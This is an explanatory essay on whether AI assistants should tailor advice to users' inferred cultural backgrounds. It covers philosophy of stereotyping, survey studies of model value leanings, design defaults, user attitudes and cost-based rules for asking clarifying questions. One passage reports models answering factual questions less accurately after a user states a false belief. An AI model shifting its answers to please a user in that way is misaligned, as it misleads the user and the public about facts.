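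Gardiner might also object that encroachment requires people to ignore unpleasant facts. But people can raise the standard for a belief without believing the opposite. An assistant could keep its 64% estimate and decline to conclude anything about Mei from it. Gardiner could accept that policy too, as a sensible way to act under uncertainty. A designer can therefore raise the threshold for tailoring without first deciding whether morality affects which beliefs are justified.

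It is hard to explain how a correct guess could wrong someone if the account is based only on the harm that mistakes do. If the diner does leave a small tip, Spencer made no mistake, but Basu would say he may still have wronged the diner. Basu's 2019 paper therefore distinguishes the risk of being wrong from the moral risk of wronging someone through a belief. Adding this moral risk makes the account depend again on the disputed premise that beliefs can wrong people.

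### Weighing a reading, settling on it and saying it aloud

An assistant can use an accurate generalization in several ways, some more objectionable than others. It can give one interpretation more weight, treat that interpretation as settled, or tell a user what people like them want.

Giving a reading more weight is the easiest to defend. Blum discusses a teacher who knows that Latino students have the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks she shouldn't treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out. But she might reasonably watch more closely for signs that he is struggling and step in sooner. Similarly, an assistant might be quicker to notice a hint that Mei is worried about her father's standing with his relatives, and still write a reply that works for both readings.

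Giving too much weight to a person's cultural background can wrong them even without a stereotype. Blum imagines Mary, who has a well-informed and varied picture of Japanese people but constantly mentions that her acquaintance Noriko is Japanese. Noriko is also a lawyer and a daughter, and has political ambitions, and she comes to feel that Mary doesn't see her as an individual. An assistant could do this to Mei by mentioning Chinese customs every time she asked about her family, even if everything it said about those customs was correct.

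When the assistant treats its interpretation as settled, Mei sees only one kind of advice. If the reply is all about winning consent, she can't tell that the assistant considered anything else, or that her name influenced the choice. Eidelson would object if the assistant had disregarded her own words, and Bolinger would object if the evidence was too weak given the harm a mistake could do. People who think that only actions can wrong someone could also object, because giving her the advice is an action.

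Even an accurate generalization may mislead when said aloud. Suppose the reply to Mei begins, "In Chinese families, a daughter usually wants her father's blessing." Beeghly discusses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's argument that statements like "women are submissive" can be literally true in some societies but still falsely convey that women are submissive by nature. Beeghly answers that speakers don't always mean this, since many people explain such differences by upbringing. But Mei can't easily tell which explanation, if any, lies behind a chatbot's sentence.

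The sentence can also sound to Mei like a standard she has failed to meet. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* examines discrimination against people whom others don't consider proper members of their group because they lack the traits expected of it. Mei has already accepted a job against her father's wishes. If she hears that Chinese daughters want their father's blessing, she may take it to mean she is a bad daughter, or not really Chinese. The claim could be true of 70% of women in her position and still put that pressure on the other 30%. But if the assistant states its assumption, she can at least object to it.

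None of these accounts explains everything that seems wrong in these examples, and Beeghly concludes in a 2025 book that no single account will. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, describes Beeghly's position as radical pluralism, the view that disrespect, harm, prejudice, inequality and other wrongs tend to occur together but don't always. Beeghly wants people who have experienced stereotyping to help identify the wrongful cases. Puddifoot finds much to admire in the book but doubts that consulting these people can settle disputes, because on Beeghly's broad definition everyone has experienced stereotyping, and people disagree about whose experience should count for most. Developers would face the same difficulty if they asked a hundred women called Mei whether the sentence about Chinese families was disrespectful, because the women would probably disagree.

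### Does it help, is it lawful, and would users agree?

Developers have to decide what their systems will do before philosophers agree. For each application and each kind of background, Jin and colleagues propose asking three questions, which they draw from three traditions in moral philosophy:

- Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one? This comes from consequentialism, which judges actions by their results.
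- Does using the background break any law or regulation, such as those on privacy or discrimination? They associate this with deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules.
- After wide discussion, do people agree that the tailoring is acceptable, and have users been told about it and asked for consent? This comes from contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree to.

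To answer their question about benefit, Jin and colleagues recommend considering the user, other people the answer affects and society at large, in both the short and the long term. In one of their experiments, a user stated a true or false belief, such as that the earth is round or that it is flat, and then asked an unrelated factual question, such as whether vaccination causes autism. Six of the eight models, including GPT-4, answered correctly about 7 to 9.5 percentage points less often after the false statement. Jin and colleagues classify this drop as good for the user's immediate satisfaction and bad for society. But they measured only accuracy, so the satisfaction is an assumption, and a wrong answer about vaccines could harm the user too.

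Mei may be pleased with advice today but not in a year, and her father's interests may also count. Jin and colleagues ask developers to acknowledge such uncertainty but don't say how to weigh her interests against his.

The legal question is narrower than the moral tradition it comes from. Kant and W. D. Ross, whom the paper cites for deontology, wrote about moral duties, many of which are not required by law. Spencer's private belief breaks no law, and the Supreme Court upheld the citizenship rule in *Nguyen*. Eidelson's requirement would fit this tradition well, but a developer who checked only for legal violations would never ask whether the assistant had given proper weight to Mei's choice. The paper's appendix usefully adds that if a system saves its guess that Mei is Chinese, developers must also consider who else could see it and how it might be used in later conversations.

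The three questions can also give conflicting answers. Tailoring might be legal and help most users, yet users might reject it once they learned about it. Jin and colleagues don't rank the questions. They recommend deciding case by case and leave the answers to surveys, panel discussions and lawmakers. Their proposed workflow then requires a yes or no for each application. If tailoring is ethical but absent, developers should add it. If it is unethical but present, they could disguise the cues in the user's message or try to remove the model's ability to infer the user's background. A yes or no for "family advice to Chinese users" would not distinguish an assistant that gives one interpretation slightly more weight from one that tells Mei what Chinese daughters want.

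The paper doesn't discuss one difficulty with asking users to agree. Suppose a survey found that 70% of users with Chinese names welcomed family advice tailored to their background. That would be an accurate generalization, but a developer who took it as Mei's consent would be applying it to her without asking.

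## Is there a neutral default, and do users want it?

A developer who thinks guessing users' cultures is too risky could have the assistant ignore names, spelling and location, so that Mei and Emma get the same advice. But that advice may not suit them equally well, because whatever the assistant suggests about fathers will fit some families better than others. A default can be neutral in that everyone gets the same answer, and still favour views that are more common in some societies.

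### Which societies the defaults resemble

Researchers usually look for such a leaning by giving a model questions from an international survey and comparing its answers with people's. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. They told each model to answer ten questions as an average human being, then placed it on a map that political scientists use to compare countries. One axis runs from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression and tolerance, and the other from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan out of 107 countries and territories. The models varied in how traditional they were, but all five leaned towards self-expression.

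Telling GPT-4o to answer as someone from a particular country had mixed effects. Telling it to answer as a Jordanian cut its distance from Jordan on the map from 4.10 to 0.36, but telling it to answer as a Finn increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger, more recent test of another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Claude answered 55 World Values Survey questions on religion, gender, tolerance, politics, economics and moral issues such as divorce, five times each, and Pourdavood compared the answers with the averages for 90 countries. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The correlations for Pakistan and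 Libya were below 0.3. The United States ranked only 14th, so this default is not simply American.

Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree and left out topics on which they mostly agree, such as the importance of family. The results therefore describe Claude's leaning only on divisive topics, and Claude may be much closer to people everywhere on other topics.

The study also reports that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. Comparing a single answer with national averages makes Claude seem more extreme than it is. When Claude rated how justifiable homosexuality is, it chose 10 out of 10, while the highest country average was 9.02. But if 80% of a country's people chose 10 and the rest chose 5, the average would be 9. Someone there who chose 10 would be outside the range of averages and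 still agree with most people in that country. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the result. The correlations are better evidence of a leaning, since they depend on the pattern across many questions.

### Does another language bring another default?

If this leaning affected only English, a model fluent in Danish might have a Danish default. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models with better language skills match local values more closely. They compared three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's, up to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

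The researchers asked a model to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic and to write each person's reply, rather than asking for the model's own opinion. Another model labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers then correlated the share of imaginary people in favour of each topic with the share of real people in favour. The prompts didn't name a country, so any local leaning had to come from the language.

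Gemma models with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was clearly true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values less well. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch. Three leaned American in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

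The best match with human opinion was only about 0.4, and the models' answers varied more than people's when the researchers reworded the questions. This instability predicted a poor match better than weak language skills did. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that fluency is enough, but its ranking of the six models is less reliable, and all of them are now old.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. They measured improvement like this:

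improvement = distance of the plain English answer from people's answers − distance of the new answer from people's answers

The distances run from 0 to 1. Translating the question often changed a model's answer, but it reduced the average distance by only 0.012 for Gemini and slightly increased it for the other three. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer worked much better, reducing the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. Telling it that the user was from that country reduced the distance only to 0.336.

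GPT-5.4 apparently has information about local values that its ordinary answers don't reflect. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether those answers should reflect it.

### Does a survey answer predict advice?

People rarely ask chatbots survey questions, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's answers to such questions may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation, even if people's survey answers correlate with what they do. According to *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-oriented answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models' stated preferences are sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models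 can match people's average answers to individual questions while combining answers in ways people don't. For example, the models' answers about national pride were more consistent with one another than people's were.

Two studies from 2026 therefore tested advice. Pourdavood rewrote the 55 survey questions as personal dilemmas, such as a father asking how to respond to his son coming out as gay. A second copy of Claude judged the position each reply implied. A person who checked 40 of these judgements mostly agreed with them, though Pourdavood points out that the checker and the model may share Western assumptions.

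Claude gave competing views equal weight in only 5% of the replies. In 61%, it presented several perspectives but leaned towards one, and in another 30% it gave a clear recommendation. On gender and family, 80% of the replies were clear recommendations.

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to ten dilemmas for users from ten countries. Two of the dilemmas are close to Mei's, one about a career that conflicts with parents' wishes and the other about an eldest child and a move abroad. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (most group-oriented) to 5 (most individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's average answer to a related survey question, converted to the same scale. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and it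 leaned that way on eight of the ten dilemmas, including the two like Mei's. But advice about challenging a manager was more deferential than the survey answers.

The figure of 0.76 is hard to interpret. The survey question that stands in for the eldest child's dilemma is about obedience, and a 3 on that question may not mean the same thing as a 3 for a page of advice. The two scoring models' ratings also correlated only moderately, at 0.58.

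Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist than the survey, and Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries. If the models had given every country identical advice, the gap (advice minus survey) would still have been lowest for Japan, and could have been negative without any stereotype.

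The studies also differ on what happens when a user names a country. Pourdavood added "I'm writing to you from" and a country to each dilemma, and the position Claude's advice implied didn't change in three-quarters of cases. Jeripity Venkata found that a sentence such as "I am from India" made all three models' advice noticeably more group-oriented. Both findings could be right, because a reply can show more concern for a user's family without changing its position on divorce. The wording may matter too, since an expatriate can write from India without being from there.

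Neither study measured which advice users would have preferred. Together with the surveys, the two studies make it likely that an assistant ignoring Mei's name would lean towards the decision-first reading. That reading happens to fit her words "I have accepted it". But the same assistant might also lean that way for a woman who wrote that she was still undecided, when nothing in her message would justify it.

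### Four kinds of default

Developers can choose a default instead of accepting whatever leaning a model picks up in training. They have at least four options, which lead to different answers even to simple questions.

| Default | What temperature should I set the oven to? | How do I tell my father? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed standard | Always in Celsius | Always advises telling him plainly |
| The majority practice | In the unit that most users have | Follows the reading that most users would want |
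| A plural answer | 180°C or 350°F | Offers wording for each reading |
| Avoiding the culture-dependent part | "A moderate oven" | Helps her choose a time and place |

A fixed standard is predictable. The developer can publish it, and nobody gets a different answer because of their name. Pourdavood notes that a universalist, who thinks the same principles apply everywhere, would see uniform advice as an advantage. The argument is most persuasive where adapting to local norms would be harmful. For example, few people would want an assistant to be more tolerant of beating children because the user comes from a country where it is more accepted.

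The drawback is that somebody has to choose the standard, and users it doesn't fit must work around it. In CAPRI, models given no cues usually preferred metric units, so an American would have to convert an oven temperature, which takes seconds. Mei's task is harder if she wants her father's blessing. She would have to notice that the advice assumes she doesn't need it and then explain why she does, and a user who trusts the assistant may not notice the assumption.

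Following the majority avoids imposing the developer's own view, but the developer must still decide whose majority counts. With the earlier invented figures for country A, if half of users came from there, 55% of all users would want the family-first reading, and the assistant would coach everyone to seek consent. If only a fifth came from there, 46% would want it, and the assistant would tell everyone to announce the decision. The advice Mei got would therefore depend on the mix of users, which could change with where the company advertised.

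Standard training may already push models in this direction. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that training on people's ratings tends to fit a model to the average preference and treat disagreement as noise. One alternative they describe is distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. This suits simulations of public opinion better than advice. If 55% of users wanted the family-first reply and 45% wanted the other, such an assistant would give the family-first reply at random 55% of the time. It would match the user's preference about 50% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% if it always gave the family-first reply.

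For advice, Sorensen and colleagues suggest what they call Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In their version, an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question x is the set of all its reasonable answers:

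W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

The Overton window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers to it. An Overton-pluralistic reply covers the whole set instead of picking one answer. A reply that gave only two of five reasonable answers would be plural, but it would not be Overton-pluralistic.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers and removing those with too little support. Suppose that of 100 women who sent Mei's message, 60 wanted help telling their fathers, 30 hoped for consent, seven mainly wanted to prevent a quarrel between their parents, and three were wondering whether to withdraw from the job. The reply would cover three of these wishes with a threshold of 5% but only two with a threshold of 10%, so whoever sets the threshold decides whether the reply helps the seven women who wanted to prevent a quarrel.

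The concept also needs some adjustment for Mei's case. Sorensen and colleagues mainly consider questions whose answers people dispute. With Mei, it is unclear what she is asking for, and a survey of what the public considers reasonable wouldn't reveal that. Researchers would have to survey people who had been in her position.

A plural answer is also longer. Mei would have to read advice about winning consent even if she had settled the matter months ago, and she might then wonder whether to reopen it. If one reading suits far more people, giving both equal space could also mislead her through false balance. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that an answer can cover a range of views without matching how common they are. A developer therefore has to decide separately how much space each view gets. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support each answer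 has, but add that current models struggle to do this. They also concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral. The 61% of Claude's replies that presented several perspectives but leaned towards one show that a plural answer can easily favour one view.

Avoiding the culture-dependent part can work when that part is small. The assistant could help Mei choose a quiet evening, gather the details of the job and open with "Dad, I'd like to talk to you about the offer," which fits both readings. But she asked how to tell him, and she needs help with what to say next. If every reply stopped at the opening, the assistant would treat all users fairly but wouldn't help them much.

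Deciding what to avoid also takes judgement. In Pourdavood's survey, Claude readily rejected the claim that men make better leaders than women but often declined to say whether it believed in God. When Pourdavood removed the instruction to complete a survey, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15% to 44%. Its positions were almost identical on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instruction, so declining more often made its leaning harder to see but didn't remove it.

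An answer can also favour one outlook by what it leaves out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) argues that models may systematically leave out religion, because they tend towards a Western, secular profile. If Mei is a Methodist, she might want to talk to her minister before her father. An assistant that never mentions religion in family advice wouldn't offend her, but it would miss that option. The same paper cites a study of 19 models that found differences in ideology linked to where their developers were based, and concluded that maximal neutrality may be impossible.

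### What users say they want

If every default has drawbacks, it matters which ones users would rather accept. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues investigated this in *Personalization in Practice*, using a survey and a field study conducted in April and May 2025. All participants lived in the United States, and each study had equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The results are therefore about race and gender among Americans, not national culture, and provide almost no evidence about a user like Mei.

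In the survey, 1,200 people each saw 20 questions drawn at random from a list of 60, such as what to make for dinner or how to write a piece of code. They ticked the ones for which they wanted personalization, which the researchers defined as automatic, unrequested tailoring based on known or inferred information about the user. Anyone who ticked a question then chose which characteristics the chatbot should use.

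Dinner came top, with 66% wanting a personalized answer, and code came last, at 21%. The table shows some averages for groups of questions.

| Type of question | Share wanting personalization |
|---|---|
| Travel | 57% |
| Employment | 53% |
| Relationships | 49% |
| Health | 41% |
| Education | 34% |
| Legal | 31% |
| Technology | 30% |

If a developer had followed the majority on each of the 60 questions, at least a fifth of respondents would still have disagreed with each choice. Respondents were almost evenly divided on relationships, the category closest to Mei's question, though none of the 60 questions was about a disagreement with a parent.

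People who wanted personalization did not necessarily want the chatbot to use their race. White respondents most often wanted race considered for a question about a haircut (only 27% did), and Black respondents for a poem about identity and belonging (only 36%). Someone who wants personalized dinner suggestions may be thinking of her allergy or her budget.

Respondents also wrote their own instructions for a chatbot. The most common theme was not to personalize for work, which 22% asked for, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Food came up in 18% of the instructions and demographics in only 1%. Some instructions were too vague for a developer to act on, such as asking the chatbot to personalize wherever a unique response was needed.

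The chatbot's apparent identity slightly affected how often respondents wanted personalization. Some respondents saw a white woman called Kate as its face, some saw a Black woman called Imani, and others saw no face. Respondents wanted personalization for 43.5% of questions when the face was Kate and 40.6% when it was Imani. Both Black and white respondents wanted their own race considered more often when the chatbot's race differed from theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may treat the face as a sign of who the product is for, and want more personalization when it seems to be for someone else.

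### What people's own accounts produced

Wang and colleagues then asked 800 people to put 13 questions to their own chatbot accounts, 400 on ChatGPT and 400 on Gemini, and to send back the answers. Seven of the questions asked for five recommendations, such as films or cuisines, and matched topics in the survey. The researchers measured personalization as:

personalization = 1 − average share of users who received each of the five most common recommendations

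If each of the five most common films went to 30% of users, the score would be 70%. By this measure, both chatbots personalized more than people in the survey wanted on most topics, including films. They personalized less than people wanted on cuisines and dating apps.

The measure is better at detecting sameness than personalization. A chatbot that picked films at random would get a high score without using any information about its users, so some of the apparent excess may just be variety. A low score is more informative, because a chatbot that gives nearly everyone the same list can't be tailoring it much. On ChatGPT, 378 of 387 people got both Italian and Mexican among their five cuisines. Four got Ethiopian, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese.

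A chatbot can also tailor its answers too little for some users and guess wrongly about others. When recommending dating apps, ChatGPT suggested one aimed at queer people to only 14 of the 77 queer users. It suggested Grindr, which mainly serves queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom were queer men.

Answers differed little by race or gender. Both chatbots recommended different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also recommended different credit cards and neighbourhoods. These differences were significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but most others weren't. The researchers then repeated the recommendation questions with synthetic users who stated their race, as in the study by Kantharuban and colleagues. GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Black Panther* to every Black synthetic user and 6% of white ones. In the field study, only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users received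 that recommendation.

A developer who relied on the synthetic test would greatly overestimate how much race affected ordinary answers. But the small differences in real accounts don't show that the chatbots had a neutral default. Many accounts may have contained few cues, since 40% of the ChatGPT users had nothing stored in memory. The accounts used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Products that remember more about their users could produce larger differences.

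People's attitudes seemed to change during the field study. When ChatGPT users first looked at their stored memories, 91% said they would keep using the feature. At the end, 26% chose to keep personalization on, and the figures for Gemini were almost the same. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to what people had seen. But participants had to turn personalization on for the study, so some may only have been restoring their usual settings. The final question may also have contributed, because it asked whether they wanted instructions for turning personalization off and listed keeping it on last.

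### The double bind

In the survey, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were about stereotyping and about overly generic answers. Black respondents were more worried about both than white respondents, and women more than men. Overall, respondents worried slightly more about generic answers than about stereotyping. A simple choice between more and less personalization can't satisfy someone who has both worries.

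Wang and colleagues describe this as a double bind, an idea they take from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji. In Hirji's account, people in an oppressive double bind become "a mechanism in their own oppression" whichever option they choose. If a Black user turns personalization on, she may get better answers but risks being stereotyped. If she turns it off, she gets answers designed for someone else and accepts a product that treats that person as the norm. White men face the same choice, but they are less likely to be stereotyped or poorly served by the default.

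The survey supports part of this argument. It shows that Black respondents saw more risk in both choices, but not that either one harmed them. A list of dinner ideas without Ethiopian food is disappointing, but calling it part of someone's oppression requires further argument. The wording may also have affected the results. Before being asked about generic answers, respondents read that internet users tend to be wealthier, more educated, suburban, and Asian or white, and that the default might target this "mainstream user". That could have increased worry among people who didn't fit the description.

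Black and white respondents were about equally willing to turn personalization on, and more than half of each group would have enabled every type the survey offered. A company that looked only at its settings data would see little difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues think shared privacy concerns may have outweighed other concerns in respondents' decisions.

Mei could face a similar choice, between being coached to win her father's permission and getting a script that assumes his approval doesn't matter much. Part of her difficulty would be that the switch doesn't let her have the assistant remember her job but ignore her name. The survey's questions about settings had the same limitation, because respondents could turn each type of personalization on or off but couldn't choose which of their characteristics it used.

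Wang and colleagues suggest changing the default so that more of the discomfort falls on the majority, for instance by making its content less Western. This would be a minor inconvenience in a list of five cuisines, because anyone who doesn't want Ethiopian food can cook one of the other four. The change suits family advice less well. If the default reply began with ways to win a father's blessing, Emma might have to read several paragraphs she had no use for before reaching the help she wanted.

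## When should an AI ask instead of guessing?

An assistant could ask Mei whether she hopes for her father's consent, which would avoid both guessing and the drawbacks of every default. But people come to an assistant for answers, and one that asked a question before every recipe would soon become tiresome. A designer needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

### Comparing the costs

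Decision theorists compare options like these by their expected loss, which is the harm an option could do, weighted by how likely that harm is. A correct guess costs the user nothing, so the expected loss of guessing depends only on the mistakes:

expected loss of guessing = chance of error × harm of an error

Asking a question takes up every user's time, even when the assistant would have guessed correctly. An answer that covers several cultural backgrounds also takes everyone a little longer to read, since it includes advice meant for somebody else. The assistant should choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

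Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wrong advice would do Mei 10 units of harm, an answer covering both readings would do 2, and a question would do 1. The earlier calculation, which combined her likely background with her own words, left a 31% chance that she wants the family-first reading. Guessing the decision-first reading therefore has an expected harm of 3.1, and the assistant should ask because a question does the least harm. Giving an oven temperature in the wrong unit might do only 2 units of harm, and the user's phone number or address might reduce the chance of error to 3%. The expected harm of guessing is then 0.06, less than that of a question, so the assistant should guess.

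| Request | Guess | Plural answer | Question | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei's message | 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 | 2 | 1 | Ask |
| Mei's message, if a question costs her 3 | 3.1 | 2 | 3 | Plural answer |
| Oven temperature, with good cues | 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 | 0.1 | 1 | Guess |
| Oven temperature, with no cues | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | Plural answer |

In Mei's case, a guess has a 31% chance of being wrong, so asking is better whenever a mistake would do more than about 3.2 units of harm. The result therefore holds even if the harm isn't exactly 10. For the oven, where the chance of error is 3%, a mistake would have to do more than 33 units.

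The table assumes that Mei's reply will settle the matter, but she might answer "a bit of both". *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) allows for this with a rule that a robot given unclear instructions should ask only if the answer would lower the expected cost of its decision by more than the cost of asking. If Mei's reply still left a 10% chance of error, the total cost of asking would be 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, the same as for a plural answer.

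A designer might also think that some mistakes do harm beyond their practical effects. If the assistant visibly guessed from Mei's name, a wrong guess could insult her as well as mislead her, and other women with Chinese names would keep receiving the same insult. The designer could add 5 to the harm of such errors, raising it from 10 to 15. Guessing is better than asking only when the chance of error is below the burden of the question divided by the harm of an error, so this change would lower the limit from 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, to 1 ÷ 15, or about 6.7%.

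The surcharge need not apply to every guess about Mei. If the assistant guesses the decision-first reading, it relies on her statement that she has accepted the job, so a mistake would not obviously be based on her group. But if Basu is right that even a correct belief can wrong someone, applying the surcharge only to errors is too lenient. The surcharge of 5 would then apply to every guess based on her group, and since asking a question counts for only 1, the assistant would always ask instead.

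People seem to make similar trade-offs. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 125 native English speakers in Britain and the United States scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. Not knowing which kind customers preferred made participants more likely to list everything if the menu was short, since that took little effort, and more likely to ask if it was long.

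In a second experiment, people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction. They were more inclined to ask if a mistake meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer than if it meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet. But this difference was small, and whether there was any doubt at all mattered more. People were much more inclined to ask when there were two possible cabinets than when there was one, but a third cabinet made no further difference. So people respond to both doubt and harm, though less precisely than they would if they followed the formula.

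### Where the numbers could come from

A developer can test the assistant's estimates of its chance of error by having it guess and then asking users what they wanted. Guesses it rated 31% likely to be wrong should be wrong 31% of the time. The developer has to check small groups separately, because an assistant that underestimates how much a group's members differ will ask them too few questions.

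*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) measures the burden of a question by its length. In the main experiments, a question of up to 100 words carried no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose linearly to 1 at 200 words, on a scale where a perfect answer was worth 1. The user's reply was allowed 50 words. This measure is easy to calculate and to adjust for impatient users, but it ignores how intrusive a question is, so "What is your ethnicity?" would carry no penalty.

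The harm of an error is the hardest number to estimate. A company can see at once when users leave a conversation because the assistant asked them something. If bad advice leads to a quarrel between Mei and her father a week later, the company will probably never hear about it. A developer who relied on usage data alone would therefore tend to overestimate the harm of questions relative to that of mistakes. Someone would also have to decide whether to count the father's distress, and whether to use the average harm for a mistake that is trivial for most users but serious for a few.

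These are partly moral judgements, so data alone can't settle them, but the formula helps people find where they disagree. A designer who wants the assistant to guess in Mei's case has to claim that the error rate is below 31%, that errors do little harm, or that questions are a heavy burden, and others can challenge each claim separately.

### How often models ask

Early research found that models and people check their understanding differently. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) studied clarifying questions, follow-up questions and other ways people make sure they understand each other. Mental health supporters, for example, may take several turns to clarify what someone means before offering help. The study compared what people said in such conversations with what models generated, and found poor agreement between the two across a range of models. It noted that developers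 design models to follow instructions, so models may carry out a request literally when they should first check what the user means.

By 2023, models could ask useful questions if researchers set them up to do so. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model interviewed users in ordinary language about what they wanted. This sometimes captured their preferences more accurately, and with less effort from them, than methods such as having users write their own prompts.

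Newer models still seem unlikely to ask unless told to. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested assistants on 2,000 factual questions, each with several possible meanings, and had another model play a user with one meaning in mind. The assistants could answer or ask. Those that only reasoned in writing before each step rarely asked, which made their answers noticeably less accurate. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low", and other reasoning models followed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to check whether they understood the request. Step-by-step reasoning made models better at using cues in CAPRI, so it may improve their guesses while making them less likely to ask.

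The researchers' own method, REVOIR, applies a version of the expected-loss rule before each reply. The assistant goes through four steps:

1. It lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts possible replies and possible questions.
3. It simulates the user's answer to each question and estimates how much that answer would improve its reply.
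4. It asks only if the improvement is worth more than the burden on the user.

A more common approach is to keep asking until the assistant is fairly sure what the user means. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods designed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Some of those questions presumably made little difference to the answer.

Training a model to ask questions doesn't guarantee that it will judge well when to ask them. In a simulated kitchen, an assistant had to prepare meals for users without knowing their preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% of these preferences. REVOIR, a method that needed no training, satisfied 56% to 59% while asking about a fifth as many questions. It had examples of other users' preferences, but satisfied about half even without them. The comparison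 is a little unfair to the trained model, because its designers had not tried to limit its questions.

The case for asking is weaker when users can correct a mistake afterwards. When the simulated users could do this, REVOIR asked fewer questions, while the other methods asked more. Suppose correcting the assistant would mean a loss of 2 for Mei. If she was certain to notice a wrong guess, the expected loss from guessing would be 0.31 × 2 = 0.62, which is less than the loss from asking a question. If she noticed only half the time, it would be 0.31 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10), or about 1.9, and the assistant should ask. Guessing would be better only if she noticed at least about 85% of the time. A user who asks for an omelette and gets dairy milk in it can see the problem, but Mei may not realise that sensible advice is based on a false assumption about her.

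Language models simulated the users in all these tests, and a simulated user doesn't feel annoyed or singled out. The tasks were factual questions and cooking, so the results are little help in deciding how often an assistant should ask people about their families.

### What to ask

"Do you want his agreement, or only to tell him?" is a more useful question than "What is your culture?" because the assistant learns directly what it needs to know. If the user named a culture, the assistant would still have to guess what the user wants.

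The invented numbers show how little the answer about culture would be worth. Suppose Mei's answer revealed whether she came from country A. If she did, the chance of the family-first reading would be 37%. Guessing would cost 3.7, so the assistant would do better to give a plural answer at a cost of 2. If she didn't, the chance would be 14%, and the assistant could guess at a cost of 1.4. Given what she wrote, there is about a 73% chance that she comes from country A. The expected loss after her answer is therefore:

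0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1.4 ≈ 1.8

The question adds another 1, bringing the total to 2.8. The assistant would have done better to give a plural answer straight away, for a total of 2. Asking whether she wants her father's agreement adds 1 and should leave little to guess.

If Mei grew up in Leeds with parents from Chengdu, she may not have a simple answer to "What is your culture?" It is better to ask directly about the detail the assistant needs, including which conventions the user follows. An assistant giving a recipe to an American who has just moved to Paris can ask "Does your oven show Celsius or Fahrenheit?", since the answer to "Which country are you from?" would lead it to the wrong unit.

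A question with two options leaves out anyone who wants something else. Mei might mainly want to stop her parents from quarrelling over her decision. An open question, such as "What matters most to you in this conversation with him?", would let her say so, but it takes more thought to answer. Adding "or is it something else?" to the two options is a reasonable compromise. The "only" in "only to tell him" could also suggest that a good daughter would want more, so "mainly to tell him" puts less pressure on her.

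### What doctors learned about asking

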